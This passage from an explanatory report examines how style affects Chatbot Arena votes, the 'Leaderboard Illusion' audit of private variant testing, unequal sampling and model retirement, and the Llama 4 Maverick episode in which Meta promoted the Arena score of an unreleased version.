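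This inference depends on the rest of the model being right. Three numbers can't describe everything a prompt calls for, so some differences between prompts may show up in the model as differences between people. A stronger test would follow the same voters through dozens of battles and check whether those who like tables in one answer also like them in the next.

### From votes to demand

Caoui then used the estimated tastes to work out how much consumers had gained from a year of new models. He first changed the mix of prompts to match a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. The new mix leaves out multimedia and miscellaneous requests. Practical guidance and writing each make up almost a third of it, information seeking about a quarter, and coding and maths together only about 8%. Within each topic, the prompts still come from Arena's users.

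People outside Arena usually have to choose a model before they see its answer. Caoui therefore assumed that they know how each model typically writes on each topic, for instance that one often uses tables and another uses difficult words. This assumption may be fair for people who use several models every day, but most people choosing their first chatbot probably don't know this.

He calculated the benefit under the two extreme assumptions described earlier: users either pick the best model for each prompt or commit to one company. Those who commit choose the company whose models suit them best overall, and then use whichever of its models is best for each prompt. To find out how much of the gain came from capability, he recalculated the 2025 figure with every model writing in the average style of 2024. The results, in units of utility, were:

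| Assumption | July 2024 | July 2025 with 2024 style | July 2025 | Gain | Share due to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for each prompt | 4.60 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 38% | 61% |
| One company per user | 3.38 | 4.43 | 5.21 | 54% | 58% |

The rest of the gain came from style. If users choose a model for each prompt, capability accounts for 71% of the gain in coding and 68% in maths, but only 56% in practical guidance.

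Users who commit to one company gain 54%, compared with 38% otherwise, mostly because they start from a lower level. The gains in units are about the same, 1.75 in one case and 1.83 in the other. Caoui applied both percentages to the same starting value, so the two dollar estimates given earlier differ for the same reason.

Part of the gain credited to capability comes from having more models to choose from. Caoui's list has 11 models for July 2024 and 22 for July 2025. In this kind of calculation, every model gets its own random appeal on each prompt and the user picks the best, so a longer list helps even if the added models are no better. When users choose for each prompt, doubling the list adds the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 units, which is 40% of the total gain and about two thirds of the 1.06 units credited to capability. Some of the 22 models are near-copies, such as Claude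 Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, and real users would probably benefit less from those than calculated.

Capability's share of the gain also depends on whether length counts as style. Caoui treats it as style in his main results, though he acknowledges that longer answers are often more complete. Longer answers account for about 0.25 units of the gain, by a rough calculation from the average lengths and the estimated taste for length. Counting that part as capability would raise capability's share from 61% to about 75%. Caoui describes a check of this kind, but his December 2025 draft doesn't report the result.

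None of this shows that votes predict what people choose outside Arena. Caoui's draft doesn't compare predicted market shares with actual ones. The battles he set aside for testing can show how well his statistical model predicts other Arena votes, but not whether the voters later used the AI models they preferred. Under his assumption that each user commits to one company, the statistical model could predict every company's share in July 2025, and comparing those shares with subscriber or usage figures would test it directly. It might fail that test even if it predicts votes well, because it leaves out price, brand and the difficulty of switching.

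### Is a taste for style a bias?

Calling the effect of style a bias implies that voters would choose differently if they paid proper attention to the content. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena's voters also missed factual errors that Berkeley students caught with a search engine. Training a model to write more is also easier than training it to be right more often, so a score that rises with length gives developers a reason to pad their models' answers.

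Some of the voting looks more like good judgement than bias. In Caoui's results, tables help a model on information-seeking and practical prompts, with average effects of 0.34 to 0.41, but hurt it slightly on writing tasks. A positive tone helps in most conversations but makes little difference, or even hurts, in coding. Voters who simply liked decoration would probably reward it everywhere. The evidence of good judgement is weaker for length, which has a positive effect on every topic.

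Style also matters to people who use these products regularly, as the demand to bring back GPT-4o showed. LMArena lists tone, formatting and emotional resonance alongside helpfulness as components of preference. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that when language models grade answers in place of people, researchers should correct the ratings only where they differ from human preferences, because removing the effect of a feature that people also value could make the ratings match those preferences less well. Style control could cause the same problem. If ChatGPT's users like tables as much as Arena's voters do, removing the effect of tables from the score makes it a worse guide to what those users will enjoy.

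Style control can't settle the dispute, because its formula includes an answer's length but not how complete or correct the answer is. Suppose one model explains its reasoning step by step, which makes its answers longer and more often right, while another pads its answers with repetition. Style control gives length the same weight for both models, estimated from all the battles, so it may take too much credit from the first and too little from the second. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and used step-by-step reasoning as its example.

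The adjustment is also incomplete, because tone, reading difficulty and any other feature outside the formula still affect a model's score. Scale AI, a data company with a rival leaderboard, also adjusts for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. Since the weights are averages over all voters, a style-controlled score can't show whether a particular person would prefer the longer answer.

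Length is probably where votes and real use differ most. Arena voters usually read one pair of answers and pay nothing, while a company that buys output by the token pays more for longer answers. At the September 2026 price of Claude Fable 5, the 432 tokens that the average answer gained between 2024 and 2025 would cost about 2 cents per answer, or roughly $21,600 for a million answers. Someone who reads fifty answers a day may also tire of the thoroughness that impressed them at first, and a friendly tone can come to feel like flattery.

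An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same content at different lengths and in different formats. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of this sort. To measure continued use, a trial would also have to follow people for weeks, since someone might vote for long answers at first and later start skimming them. A simpler test is already possible because Arena publishes its text scores with and without style control. Anyone with good usage data could check which set of scores matches usage more closely.

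## An audit of private testing and unequal sampling

Before releasing a model, a company can test several versions on Arena under code names, compare their scores and release whichever did best. In April 2025, thirteen researchers argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this private testing, together with Arena's rules for choosing and retiring models, had distorted the ranking. They drew on records of about 2 million battles and studied 243 models from 42 companies and labs between January 2024 and April 2025.

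Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on the board. The Logic reported that Cohere's newest model, Command A, ranked 19th when the audit came out. The researchers disclose that Cohere had submitted models, and say they began the study because one of these, the open-weight Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. Arena also has its own interests, since some of the labs it ranks are probably its customers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the audit's claims.

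### Finding the private variants

Arena removes battles with private variants from the data it publishes. To find the variants, the researchers wrote a program that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The program asked each model which model it was and who had trained it. Arena doesn't count votes from conversations with such questions, so the program shouldn't have affected the scores.

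On the main text leaderboard, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and no more than four from any other company, leaving aside Arena's own experiments. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that read images. They couldn't tell who had made a further 14 models.

Asking models who made them can give wrong answers. Arena was testing some routers, which pass each question to another model, and these replied that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, so the researchers had to identify them by their code names. Seven of the 27 Meta variants shared the code name "unicorn-engine", and the evidence for each is one to four replies. Without those seven, Meta would still have had twice as many variants as Google.

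Meta ran most of these tests shortly before it launched Llama 4. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* as published at the NeurIPS conference, one model then entered the public leaderboard in second place, although it wasn't the version Meta let the public download. The researchers never saw the private variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had the chance to pick its highest scorer, but not that it did.

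Arena acknowledges that companies test many variants, but denies that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. In spring 2025, it counted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs tested more because they developed more. It had also helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers explain that Cohere had never tested privately before and entered variants as an experiment for the audit.

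Both sides are partly right about secrecy. The rules described how a company could test an unreleased model. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had left this out. A small lab that didn't know it could test several would probably have entered only one, and the researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

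### The best of several scores

Arena first responded on social media that it only publishes the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this did not address the main problem, which is that a company can release whichever variant scored highest and keep the other scores private.

When several variants are tested, the highest score is likely to be too high by chance, even if all the variants are equally good, because every score has a margin of error.

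The audit's appendix gives the formula needed to work out the size of the effect. Suppose a company enters N copies of one model, and each gets n votes against opponents of about the same strength. Each vote is then like a coin toss, and the standard error of a copy's estimated log strength is 2/√n. One unit of log strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Arena points, so the standard error in points is

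347.4 / √n

This gives 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11.0 after 1,000, the minimum for joining the board today. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of N scores will on average exceed the true score by a number of standard errors that depends only on N:

| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, with 3,000 votes each | In points, with 1,000 votes each |
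|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 22.0 |

If 27 identical copies of a model each received 1,000 votes, the highest of their scores would be 22 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. With three copies, the excess would still be over 40% as large, so the three-variant limit that the researchers suggest would reduce the problem but not end it.

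The two sides disagreed about the size of this effect. The first version of the audit included a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objected that this simulation contained no battles. The researchers had drawn scores at random from a bell curve centred on 1200, so the result depended entirely on the width they chose for the curve. Arena ran its own simulation starting from real data and found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

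The researchers then revised their simulation to generate battles and fit Bradley–Terry scores. It now shows a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, though a summary box in the revised audit still gives about 100 points from ten. For 50 copies of the same model, the researchers' formula gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that is always too high. The exact figure under the same assumptions is about 14 points, close to Arena's 11.

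Most of the remaining disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average true score. Only about 4 of those points are luck. The other 38 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, which will persist as more votes come in.

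Arena argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good answer to the charge of statistical bias, because the released model would win those votes. The researchers make a stronger point about fairness between companies. In another of their simulations, a company with weaker models on average outranked a rival with stronger ones because it tested several and published the best, while the rival submitted only one.

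A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The audit has no data on how much Meta's or Google's variants differed, so applying this figure to those companies is an assumption.

### A test with real votes

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

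Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so there was no evidence that one was better. That is correct and compatible with what the researchers wanted to show. The intervals extended about 21 points above and below each score, so two copies of one model would typically score about 12 points apart by chance. The 17-point gap between the copies is unremarkable, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance, so at least part of it is probably a real difference in how much voters liked them.

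Arena's best argument about luck is that its effect shrinks as votes accumulate. If the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies of a model is 12.7 points too high after 3,000 votes, the excess should fall to about 6 points after another 3,000. By 27,000 votes, roughly what Claude Fable 5 had in September 2026, it should be under 2 points. However, a new model gets the most publicity at launch, when the excess has had the least time to shrink. At the time of the audit, Arena announced scores once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. A launch-day score could therefore come entirely from the votes that had led the company to choose that variant.

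Publicly listed near-copies can bring a similar advantage. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated a company adding one clone of its model to a leaderboard, treating Arena's published scores as the true ones. On the boards for expert questions, long conversations and coding, the higher-ranked of the two copies gained around eight places on average for some models. The benefit was much smaller on the main text board. Clones help most where each model has few votes, so the specialised rankings are the easiest to distort. Buyers with a particular job in mind may also be looking at those rankings.

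### Who gets the battles

Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data on Arena, and OpenAI's received 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models in the audit together received 29.7%. The researchers counted each appearance of a model in a battle, so the same question can count toward two companies' shares.

Arena objected that the audit reported open models' share of the data as only 8.8%, when it was 40.9% by Arena's own statistics. The gap is almost entirely due to different definitions of "open". The audit counts models with open-source licences, which had 8.9% of the data in its revised version, separately from open-weight models with more restrictive licences, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Together the two groups had 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

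The researchers also measured how often individual models appeared. For each company, they took the highest share of one day's battles that any of its models had reached:

| Provider | Highest daily share |
|---|---|
| Google | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | 34.0% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 3.4% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

These shares come from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day. OpenAI's figure, for instance, means GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles collected on 28 February 2025. Taking the maximum over many days and models exaggerates the rates of companies with many models, because they have more chances to get an unusually high sample, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

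Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Its policy also favoured new models. The data partly support this explanation. Anthropic's ageing Claude 3 Opus appeared in under 2% of battles on its busiest day, so coming from a large company didn't guarantee that a model was shown often. But newness doesn't explain all the differences. On 19 March 2025, one of Meta's private variants appeared in 27 of the 151 battles collected, while the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B, a public model whose label dates it to that month, appeared in five. Meta's variant may have been much stronger, but to favour it for that reason, Arena would have needed some idea of its strength before the votes came in.

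Chiang and colleagues had proposed a different rule when they described Arena in 2024. It chooses a pair of models with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1))

where v is the estimated variance of the pair's results and n is the number of times the two have met. This is roughly how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty about that pair, so the rule favours pairs with few battles or unpredictable results. The researchers found no evidence that Arena was using it.

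Extra battles narrow a model's margin of error but don't in themselves raise its expected score. Arena's policy adds that its weighting of battles keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this reasonably answers the concern about unequal sampling. It doesn't address private variants, because weighting can't separate luck from quality in a variant's score.

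Unequal sampling matters more for who can learn from the data. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it. A company whose model runs on someone else's servers could rely on public data or request 20% of the data from its model's battles. Private variants widen the gap because each one receives additional prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

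### Training on Arena's questions

The researchers tested how useful this data is by training three versions of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and Cohere's own examples made up the rest. Each version then answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena had selected from its users' questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

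| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. If human votes followed the same pattern, the rise would equal about 204 Arena points, and roughly three quarters of those points would come from the first 30% of Arena data.

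A higher score on ArenaHard can't show that the model got better in general, because the test's questions came from the same source as the training data. Training on Arena battles can teach a model what the site's visitors ask about, how they phrase it and what kind of answer they prefer, and that familiarity alone would raise its score. Distinguishing it from general improvement requires a test with questions from another source.

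The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, for this purpose. Accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the gain was specific to Arena. But MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can become a more helpful assistant without knowing more facts. A better check would have another group of chatbot users judge answers in their own conversations. The result also depends on what the Arena data replaced. Cohere's examples included multilingual, maths and coding tasks, which may have been poor preparation for ArenaHard's English prompts.

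Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so a 112% gain there doesn't show how a model would perform on the live site. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. The two tests rank existing models in a similar order, but a model trained specifically on Arena data might not gain as much in human votes as it does on ArenaHard. Arena is right to reject the exact figure, but the experiment still gives good reason to expect some benefit from training on Arena data.

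Repeated questions make such a benefit more likely. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within a month cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average. Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025. It now limits how many copies of the most common prompts it keeps, which removes about 10% of votes. This should reduce the benefit of preparing answers to popular questions, but a company can still learn the general style of Arena's prompts.

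The audit has no direct evidence that leading labs train on Arena data, although it would be surprising if none did. Under its policy, Arena offers conversation data to companies that test unreleased models, with the stated aim of helping improve those models.

### Models that stop appearing

Arena has to retire some models, because companies shut down old ones and each one that remains takes votes from newer ones. The researchers object that Arena retired many without telling anyone. Its public code listed 47 retired models, but the researchers counted 205 of the 243 models as silently removed, because these averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

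The 205 probably include many of the 47 on the official list. The audit's breakdown by licence implies that nearly 170 models had disappeared but were not on that list. About 64% of these were open-weight or open-source, compared with 51% of all models. The gap between open and proprietary models was smaller when official removals were included, with about 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones gone.

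Retiring a model can distort the remaining models' scores if users' questions change after it leaves. The researchers showed this by simulating four models, A to D, on two types of question. B beats D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. If questions shift towards the second type while D is still taking part, D gains points and B loses them. If D leaves before the shift, B keeps the points from its early wins and avoids the later losses. In the simulation, removing D halfway through left B and C too high, and A and D too low.

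Removals can also break the links between models. Two models that were never compared directly can still be ranked if both have battled a third, or if a longer chain of battles connects them. But if the models split into two groups with no battles between them, the votes can't show which group is stronger. When the researchers restricted the pairings in a simulation of seven models, the fitted ranking misplaced four of them.

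Both simulations show what could happen, but the audit doesn't show how far removals had shifted any real score. Users' questions certainly changed. In the researchers' data, Russian prompts grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian could have been retired before its strength had much effect on its score. It seems less likely that models would split into groups with no comparisons between them, because new models are regularly compared with established ones. In its reply, Arena didn't dispute these simulations, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

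### What Arena changed

The researchers made five recommendations. By late 2026, Arena had clearly adopted one of them:

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw it | Not adopted for private variants |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted |
| Retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not in the policy |
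| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Not in the policy |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

The public list of retired models dates from 15 June 2025, under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which has since been superseded. In that policy, Arena also promised that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the current policy, Arena promises to release only a fraction of the data.

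Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A company can test any model that isn't yet public, and can test as many variants at once as Arena's system can handle. Each variant gets its own code name and stays in battles until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the results to the company privately and removes the variant. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't pause or stop the test, and it will publish the score at the end.

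Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Private variants could therefore take part in up to 80% of battles.

The most useful change, which wasn't among the five recommendations, was to label some scores "preliminary". Since September 2025, Arena has applied this label to any privately tested model until the model has enough new votes from after its release. This addresses the luck in a best-of-N score because the company didn't use the new votes to choose which variant to release. In its reply to the audit, Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only for launches with more than ten variants tested in parallel. The final rule covers any privately tested model, though the policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

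Arena also lets a company publish a score at launch, before the model is generally available, if the public can already try it on the site. The company must confirm in writing that this is the model it will release, and must make it generally available within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

None of these rules lets the public see how many variants a company tried. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model with that number and the scores of the unreleased variants. The "preliminary" label means that a score may change, but it is the same whether the company chose the model from two variants or 27.

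### Private testing and real use

The audit provides good evidence that some companies had more chances than others to reach a high rank. It doesn't measure whether people adopted, paid for or kept using the high-ranked models. Inflated scores could still predict use well if every leading company inflated its scores by a similar amount.

The luck in a launch score should have no lasting effect on satisfaction, because users of the released model don't benefit from it. Choosing the variant that voters like best can have a lasting effect. The Decoder quotes Arena's argument that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is true as long as the voters want the same things as a model's eventual users. If they don't, a company that releases its highest-scoring variant may pass over one its customers would have preferred.

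Business customers are the clearest case where this might happen. At the time of the audit, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, only a few pages of text, so the votes didn't cover work with long contracts or large amounts of code. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst has said the ranking doesn't show whether a model suits the businesses his company sells to. He has an interest in saying so, but the limit on prompt length supports his claim.

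The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded to the audit by suggesting a ranking from OpenRouter, which is based on use. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. When Willison compared the two rankings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena and first on OpenRouter by tokens processed that month. One model in one month is weak evidence, and developers may well want different things than Arena's visitors do.

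Data on private testing would allow a more direct check. If choosing among many variants inflates scores in ways that customers don't value, models from the companies that test the most variants should be used less than other models with the same score and price. Outsiders would need Arena's counts of the variants each company tested to run this comparison.

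## The Llama 4 case: one model on the leaderboard, another on release

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with the Arena score of a different version, which had ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

### The announcement and the correction

Meta released two open-weight models, Maverick and the smaller Scout, on Saturday 5 April. In one sentence, the launch post, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance for its cost and said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

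Meta disclosed that the score belonged to another version, but the wording was easy to miss. The sentence also paired the cost of one model with the score of another. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's post, advises readers to treat the 1417 score as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in Meta's technical documentation.

Users soon reported that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) that Meta recommended. Researchers found the explanation in Meta's materials, which described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". *Llama 4*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, said that withholding the model behind the launch's main result was a major slight to Meta's community. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that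 the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this chat-optimised one "also performs well on LMArena".

Arena responded publicly two days after the launch by releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promising to add the downloadable model to the leaderboard. It also said it would update its policies, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the passages Willison reproduced, Arena put the responsibility on Meta and did not apologise for listing the model. He later called the statement a "pseudo-apology".

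By 12 April, the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

### Whether Meta broke the rules

Arena's rules arguably excluded the experimental version of Maverick, although The Verge concluded that Meta had not explicitly broken them. The policy in force at the time (LMSYS, 2024) limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use by download, through a developer interface or as a service such as Google's Bard. Visitors to Arena could encounter the experimental Maverick in a battle, but Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." If nobody could use it outside Arena, it should not have been on the public leaderboard, however Meta interpreted the policy.

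Three weeks later, Arena wrote in its reply to the audit that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 listing.

Arena has since closed most of this gap. It promised to rank only publicly released models with longer-term support, and a company that wants a score at launch must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. One version of Arena's policy also requires companies to keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta could still have tested the chat version privately, but it would have had to release that version to keep its score on the leaderboard.

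### How the two versions wrote

The released battles included users' prompts, the models' answers and the votes. The Decoder noted that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents' and often included emoji.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the experimental Maverick's answers in the released battles with the downloadable model's answers to the same prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as enthusiasm.

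The middle column of the table gives the share of prompts on which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share on which the downloadable version did. A lead of 97 points on length means the experimental version gave the longer answer on at least 97% of prompts. The last column shows how often the answer with more of a trait won in ordinary Arena battles where the two answers differed on that trait. These win rates are calculated from the researchers' analysis of 10,000 English-language battles from summer 2024.

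| Trait | Experimental version's lead, in points | Win rate in ordinary battles |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 97 | 58% |
| More bold and italics | 96 | 56.5% |
| More enthusiastic | 95 | 58.5% |
| Engages more with the user | 95 | 51% |
| More personal pronouns | 94 | 48.5% |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −14 | 63.5% |
| More formal | −37 | 53% |
| More concise | −75 | 40% |

The two versions differed on nearly every prompt in length, bold text and enthusiasm, all of which usually go with winning. In ordinary battles, only 18% of pairs differed noticeably in enthusiasm, so it had little influence on the overall results. A model that was almost always more enthusiastic than its opponents could gain much more from it.

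The three advantages can't be added together, because longer answers also tend to contain more bold text and the win rates don't adjust for this. Emoji probably didn't help much, since Arena's analysis gave them almost no weight.

The difference in following the requested format is the most relevant to customers. A developer who needs answers in a fixed layout, perhaps for another program to read, may prefer the downloadable model even though it is less fun to talk to. But this result is also one of the least certain. In a check on 101 pairs of answers, Gemini's judgments matched those of two of the researchers 95% of the time on which answer was longer, but only 67% of the time on which followed the format more strictly.

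The extra length also makes Meta's claim about cost less convincing, because at the same price per token, the high-scoring version would have cost more per answer than the released version.

### How much of the gap was style

With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. That is 110 points below its original score, but the two scores come from separate fits and can't be compared directly, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of its style. The change in rank is more informative. If length and formatting had been the whole explanation, adjusting for them should have moved the experimental version much closer to 32nd place.

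Tone probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, since the experimental version fell when Arena also adjusted for sentiment and emoji. But the extra training may also have improved the content of its answers, at least on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. The battles Arena released aren't enough to tell, because they don't include votes between the two Mavericks.

The fall of 30 places may also exaggerate the difference in quality. The Decoder pointed out that many scores on the board differed only slightly, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The downloadable model had also been out for only a week. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed its uneven early performance on companies that were still working out how to run it properly. Such problems could have lost it some votes, but they don't explain the differences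 in style well, which still appeared when Findeis and colleagues generated new answers for their study.

Al-Dahle also denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. The Arena episode is not evidence for that rumour, because tuning a model to please voters doesn't require knowing any questions in advance.

The record also does not show why Meta kept the experimental version back. Perhaps the chat training had made the model worse at other things. In its launch post, Meta wrote that the hardest part of Maverick's final training was balancing conversation with reasoning and image handling. More training for conversation might have upset that balance, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether Meta built the version specifically to do well on Arena. Meta had tested 27 private variants there before the launch, so it had many chances to learn what voters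 liked.

### Strengths and weaknesses that Arena didn't measure

The downloadable Maverick did reasonably well on standard tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven benchmarks, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 0324, which had 53. Artificial Analysis later raised Maverick's score to 50 and Scout's from 36 to 43, after it began accepting a multiple-choice answer format it had previously marked wrong. Some early criticism of Llama 4 therefore relied on scores that were later revised. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that the research group was tracking at the time of release.

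Maverick and Scout did badly on long documents. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow characters and events through a long text. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens.

Even an Arena score for the released version of Maverick would not have revealed this problem. Arena limits each prompt to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens, and Maverick failed at about 40 times that length. A company that wanted a model for long contracts could therefore have been disappointed by Maverick for reasons unrelated to the mismatch between versions.

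### What happened to use

OpenRouter's ranking for the month to 30 April, which Willison reproduced, suggests that Llama 4 was not an immediate success with developers. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B was seventh, with 261 billion tokens. Willison's description names eleven of the top twelve models, omitting fourth place, and none is a version of Llama 4. Unless Maverick or Scout was fourth, neither processed more than the 165 billion tokens of the model in twelfth place.

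Llama 4 was available for only 25 days of that month, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two other new models made the list, Quasar Alpha with 296 billion tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview with 228 billion. Maverick was also cheap, at a median price of $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.77 per million output tokens.

Maverick's absence from the list fits the downloadable model's 32nd place on Arena better than the experimental version's second place. But a low rank did not rule out heavy use, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the same list while ranked 20th. Competition explains Maverick's absence at least as well. DeepSeek V3 0324, another open-weight model, scored higher than Maverick on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenRouter offered a free version of it. Its free and paid versions together processed 641 billion tokens.

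OpenRouter's data also cover only part of the use of any open-weight model, because companies can run the model on their own computers or buy access from other providers. Meta thanked 38 partners in its announcement, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. This shows that Llama 4 was widely supported at launch, but it doesn't show how many customers chose it.

On launch day, Meta put Llama 4 into its Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Many people may have used the model there without choosing it or knowing its name. Their use would count as adoption in this comparison, but it would reflect Meta's decision about its apps far more than users' opinions of the answers.

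Llama 4 remained Meta's newest Llama model for more than a year. In August 2026, people could still download it, but the model menu on Meta's developer site (*Llama 4*) listed two newer families, Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, above it. Meta had also previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it said outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and maths benchmarks. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, on his personal site, that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

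Llama 4's difficulties began before anyone outside Meta saw its Arena score, so it would be wrong to blame this change of direction on the Arena episode. The Verge cited a report in The Information that Meta had repeatedly delayed the model because it fell short of internal expectations.

### How common such mismatches are

The Llama 4 case shows that a company can earn a high Arena score with a model its customers never receive, but not how often this happens. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns more generally that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to match the one released, but the evidence it cites is The Verge's report on Llama 4 and a post by Arena, not further cases. The Decoder thought it likely that other developers also optimise their models for the leaderboard. That is plausible, but it wouldn't mean that they release different models, because a company can tune a model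 for Arena's voters and then release that same model.

A milder mismatch occurs when one name covers several versions. Arena listed two versions of GPT-4 together, and their combined score was not accurate for either, even though nobody had submitted a special version for testing.

The Llama 4 mismatch was also unusually easy to discover. Meta had labelled the ranked version "experimental", and anyone could download the released version and compare its answers with those on Arena. Outsiders can't download a proprietary model, so they can only compare answers from the company's service with those on Arena. If the two differ, the company may have tested a special version, changed the system prompt or updated the model since the test, and outsiders can't tell which from the answers alone.

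## Do rankings change when other people vote, or vote during their own work?

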